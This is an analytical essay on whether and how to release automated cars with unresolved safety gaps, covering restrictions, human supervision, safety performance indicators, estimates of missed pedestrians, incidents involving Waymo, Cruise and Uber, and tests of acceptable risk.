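Sometimes an authority approves a car despite open gaps, or has no power to refuse it. The developers then have to decide for themselves whether to release it. The usual argument for release has five premises:

1. Only operation can close some of the gaps.
2. Restrictions limit the harm in the meantime.
3. Monitoring reveals errors in time.
4. The operator acts on what monitoring reveals.
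5. The expected benefit justifies the remaining risk to people who never agreed to it.

The argument needs all five. Good monitoring, for example, prevents nothing if managers ignore it.

### What only operation can reveal

Developers can't simulate a hazard that nobody has thought of, and they can't fully study how people behave around an empty car while a driver is sitting in it. For example, a police officer directing traffic can't make eye contact with a driver when the car is empty. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that it had no remedy ready. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA says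 it expects the true test of automated driving to come from operational experience.

Many gaps can be closed with a safety driver still in the car. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) reports on a seminar that discussed bootstrapping, a practice seen in industry. A company drives some distance with a safety driver and no crash, treats this as evidence for driving further without the driver, and keeps extending the distance. Some participants thought a company had to demonstrate driverless operation before it could sell the car. Others thought the driverless stage served marketing, and that a safety driver should stay until the evidence had been gathered.

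The statistics are also fragile, because a single crash upsets them. The manufacturer can then argue that the crash was a freak event, was someone else's fault, or can't recur in the next software build. The seminar proposed starting from the claims of a strong safety case and updating confidence in them as monitoring data arrive.

The pedestrian detector's developers can keep a driver on board while they investigate most of the link between recall and collisions. If they want to close a gap by running the vehicle without a driver, they should have to explain why a driver's presence would spoil the evidence.

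### Restrictions and their costs

| Restriction | How it limits harm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | The car avoids conditions with weak evidence | A less useful car, and no new evidence about the excluded conditions |
| Lower speed | The car stops sooner and hits less hard | Longer journeys, and faster traffic behind |
| Human supervision | Someone can correct an error | Wages, and attention that fades when errors are rare |
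| Shadow operation | The new software can't move the car | A driver for every kilometre, and no evidence of how others react to the software's decisions |
| Staged expansion | Few people encounter an error before the developers find it | Slow growth, and rare errors that may not appear in a small fleet |

The harm from an undiscovered error is roughly

$$H=\lambda\,D\,T$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of extra injuries per kilometre, $D$ the distance the fleet drives each day, and $T$ the number of days until every car has a fix. Suppose an error causes one injury per 100,000 km, each car drives 200 km a day, and the fix takes 56 days. Ten cars would cause about one injury in that time, and 1,000 cars would cause about 112. Staged expansion therefore limits harm even when nobody knows what the error is. In practice a small fleet may also take longer to reveal it.

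Lower speed helps protect people whom no detector could have found earlier. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that she had crossed between queuing vehicles and that the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², a car needs about 5.2 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 2.3 metres from 10 mph. A detector with perfect recall would not shorten either distance, so the developers would need a separate claim that the car drives slowly enough wherever children may be hidden.

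Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) works only if the car stays inside it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to restrict driving when and where flooding was more likely. Because the car had detected the water, the safety claim that failed was that it would stop for hazards it detected. Waymo acted quickly, but the new restriction depends on the weather data and the maps.

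Even stopping a vehicle can cause harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that obstructed emergency responders, in some cases because a car had immobilised itself to reduce the risk of a crash. Counting only collisions would make those stops appear safe.

### Human supervisors

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A metric that counted any detection as a success, whatever its class, would have scored the system well for most of those seconds.

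Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving. The driver was looking at her phone. Uber had recordings of its drivers' behaviour but rarely checked them, so it was not routinely monitoring the safeguard its safety argument depended on.

Supervision becomes harder as the car improves. If a detector has one dangerous miss per 10,000 km and a supervisor covers 200 km a day, she has to react within seconds to something that happens about once every 50 working days.

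Remote supervisors can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. Nobody was hit, but the remote assistance had made the car less safe. A developer who counts remote assistance as a mitigation therefore needs the assistants' error rate on the specific questions the car sends them.

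### An indicator for the pedestrian detector

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that developers attach to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported. Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into smaller claims, each of which can have its own indicator: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it can't steer around them. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as failed pedestrian detections by a single sensor channel. Indicators can also reveal design assumptions that have become false in operation, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists among the causes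 of assurance deficits.

For the pedestrian detector, the claim might be that it loses a pedestrian for half a second or longer (at least five images in a row) in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is any case in which another sensor, a later image or a reviewer confirms that a person was ahead of the car, within 40 metres, and on the road or at the kerb.

The developers could set the alarm at 16 losses in 10,000 encounters. If the true loss rate is exactly at the claimed limit, they should expect 10 losses, and the chance of 16 or more is slightly below 5%. If the true rate is twice that limit, the alarm sounds about 84% of the time. A fleet of 100 cars, each with 20 such encounters per day, would reach 10,000 encounters in five days. These percentages assume that encounters are independent. The developers also need separate counts for conditions such as night rain, as in CUBICS,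 and a new count for every software release.

They should decide how to respond to an alarm before one occurs. For example, an alarm could lower the fleet's top speed from 50 to 30 km/h until someone has explained the losses. Otherwise the people who want to keep the service running will decide what the alarm means after they have seen it.

If the developers also record emergency braking and contacts, they can check whether towns and software versions with more losses have more near-collisions. That would begin to validate the metric.

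### Pedestrians missing from the log

The detector's log contains no record of the people it misses. Other sensors can reveal some of these misses, for instance when the LiDAR tracks an upright moving object where the camera found nothing. Later images can reveal others. If the detector first marks a woman at 12 metres, software can trace her back through the stored images and record that the detector missed her at 25 metres, leaving out any time when a parked van hid her. Tracing people back through images only works if the detector eventually finds them.

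Two sensors also allow an estimate of how many people both missed. Suppose that on one set of recordings the camera finds 950 people, the LiDAR finds 900, and 870 of these are the same people. If the sensors fail independently, the total is about

$$\frac{950\times900}{870}\approx983$$

Together the sensors found 980 people, so the estimate is that both missed three. If heavy rain had hidden 20 more people from both sensors, the three counts and the estimate would be the same. Ecologists, who use this method to count animals, have the same problem with animals that avoid every trap.

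Random audits don't depend on the independence assumption. Reviewers who label randomly chosen recordings without seeing any sensor's output would find about 20 such people per 1,000 pedestrians, if they can see them. They may not be able to see them in the dark, so a few audit cars should carry a thermal camera.

Outsiders can also find cases that a system missed. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars passing illegally, including one on 19 December 2025 that passed as a child was preparing to cross. No comparable camera records how cars behave around most pedestrians.

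### Incidents that monitoring caught

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. This contradicted the claim that pulling over after a collision is safe. Cruise staff had seen the dragging on video by the next morning, so monitoring worked, but the company's first written report to NHTSA left it out. A California Assembly paper records that Cruise lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

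Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The software was already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. These failures, which better pedestrian recall would not have prevented, disproved the implicit claim that the update had preserved safe behaviour.

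Waymo found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers identified the cause in October, and the fix reached the last car on 17 November, 56 days after the first case. Waymo linked the defect to 12 police citations and no collisions. NHTSA (2025) had meanwhile opened its own investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin and asked Waymo whether it had complied with a request to stop driving at the times in question.

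The fix did not close the gap. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The fix may still have helped. By then nearly a year had passed since it was complete, compared with about two months between the faulty release and the fix, and nobody has published the number of school buses the cars met in each period. But the incidents do show that deploying a fix does not establish that the problem has stopped.

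In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June, and resumed public freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

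Rivers reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite the corrective actions taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

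Waymo noticed and acted on each of these incidents, which supports the premises about monitoring and response. The decision to lift the restrictions was the mistake. In April, the condition for lifting them was that Waymo had implemented its measures, with no stated test of whether they worked. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department now wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A gap record should include a closing test of this kind from the start.

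The incidents also came in clusters, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and encounters the same cones. An operator can limit repeats by diverting the whole fleet from a stretch of road as soon as the first car enters a closed lane.

### The charge that safety cases are paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been in service for some 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the project went ahead as though the work were complete, and nobody was required to resolve those hazards.

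Besides her concern about confirmation bias, Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that developers often write them when the design is already too expensive to change. She would rather have engineers analyse hazards from the beginning and try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but make them shorter, have people who know the system write them, and rename them "risk cases". They can also argue that doing without a safety argument is no remedy, and cite Uber, which had no dedicated safety division at the time of the Tempe crash. If a safety case includes an indicator with a threshold and an agreed response, evidence gathered after release can show that the case no longer holds. The Nimrod safety case had no such check.

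These replies address the charge that safety cases can only be paperwork, but not Leveson's complaint about evidence, since nobody has compared the number of accidents in similar projects with and without safety cases.

### What fleet crash rates show

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers, a reduction of 93%. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 84% and 97%. That estimate includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, it would be about 63 and the reduction still 89%. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious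 injuries or deaths. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on those streets.

Waymo's comparison is much weaker evidence about any one software release, because it pools them all. Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 39 million. If a new release tripled that rate and drove 25 million miles before being replaced, it would cause about two such crashes on average, with a 14% chance of causing none. The comparison also excludes freeways, where California found the imminent hazard, and Waymo considers the distance too short for a separate conclusion about deaths. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

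The crash rate is even weaker evidence about a perception component. If a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and a backup catches 99% of those, 1 in 10,000 goes undetected. The result is the same if the camera misses 1 in 1,000 and the backup catches 90%. Fleets using these two systems could have identical crash rates even though one camera misses ten times as many pedestrians as the other. The pedestrian detector's developers therefore can't cite Waymo's record to support their 95% recall, and Waymo's engineers couldn't work out their own detector's recall from it.

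Waymo says these results don't establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement through its safety case before each release.

### Three tests of acceptable risk

Car safety standards require the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that this means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall, and that acceptable safety requires more.

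A second test is positive risk balance, which requires the car to cause less harm overall than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission adopted this test for automated driving in 2017. The best justification for it is that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and that people also die while safer cars are delayed. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

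British safety law is stricter and requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator has to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A fleet that seriously injures 10 pedestrians a year where human drivers would have injured 30 passes the test of positive risk balance. But suppose radars costing £2 million a year would prevent five of the 10 injuries, and the authority values each prevented injury at £250,000. The radars cost 1.6 times their benefit, which few assessors would call grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would probably require them. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, because a fleet that injured 40 people could satisfy the cost rule if no affordable improvement existed.

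Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose the 30 people injured by human drivers would have included two road workers, while the 10 injured by the fleet include six. Total injuries fall by two thirds, but road workers are three times as likely to be hurt. SMIRK's monitor showed how a detector could produce that result. Illegal overtaking of school buses raises a similar problem. American drivers do it an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. A comparison with such drivers might excuse the sixth without making the children any safer. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats "safer than human" as only a starting point, and considers the main ethical question to be who decides, and on what data.

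A reasonable authority would combine the tests and require less harm than human drivers cause, no group of road users made clearly worse off, and every further measure that is worth its cost.

The developers of a new car face a difficulty that Waymo no longer has on its established streets. Before release, they can only estimate the car's benefit from recall, simulation and the assumed effect of their mitigations, which is the evidence that operation was supposed to validate. They can't use that benefit to justify the first stage of operation because they haven't demonstrated it yet. They have to make that stage so small, slow and well supervised that it would be acceptable even if the car turned out to be worse than a human driver.
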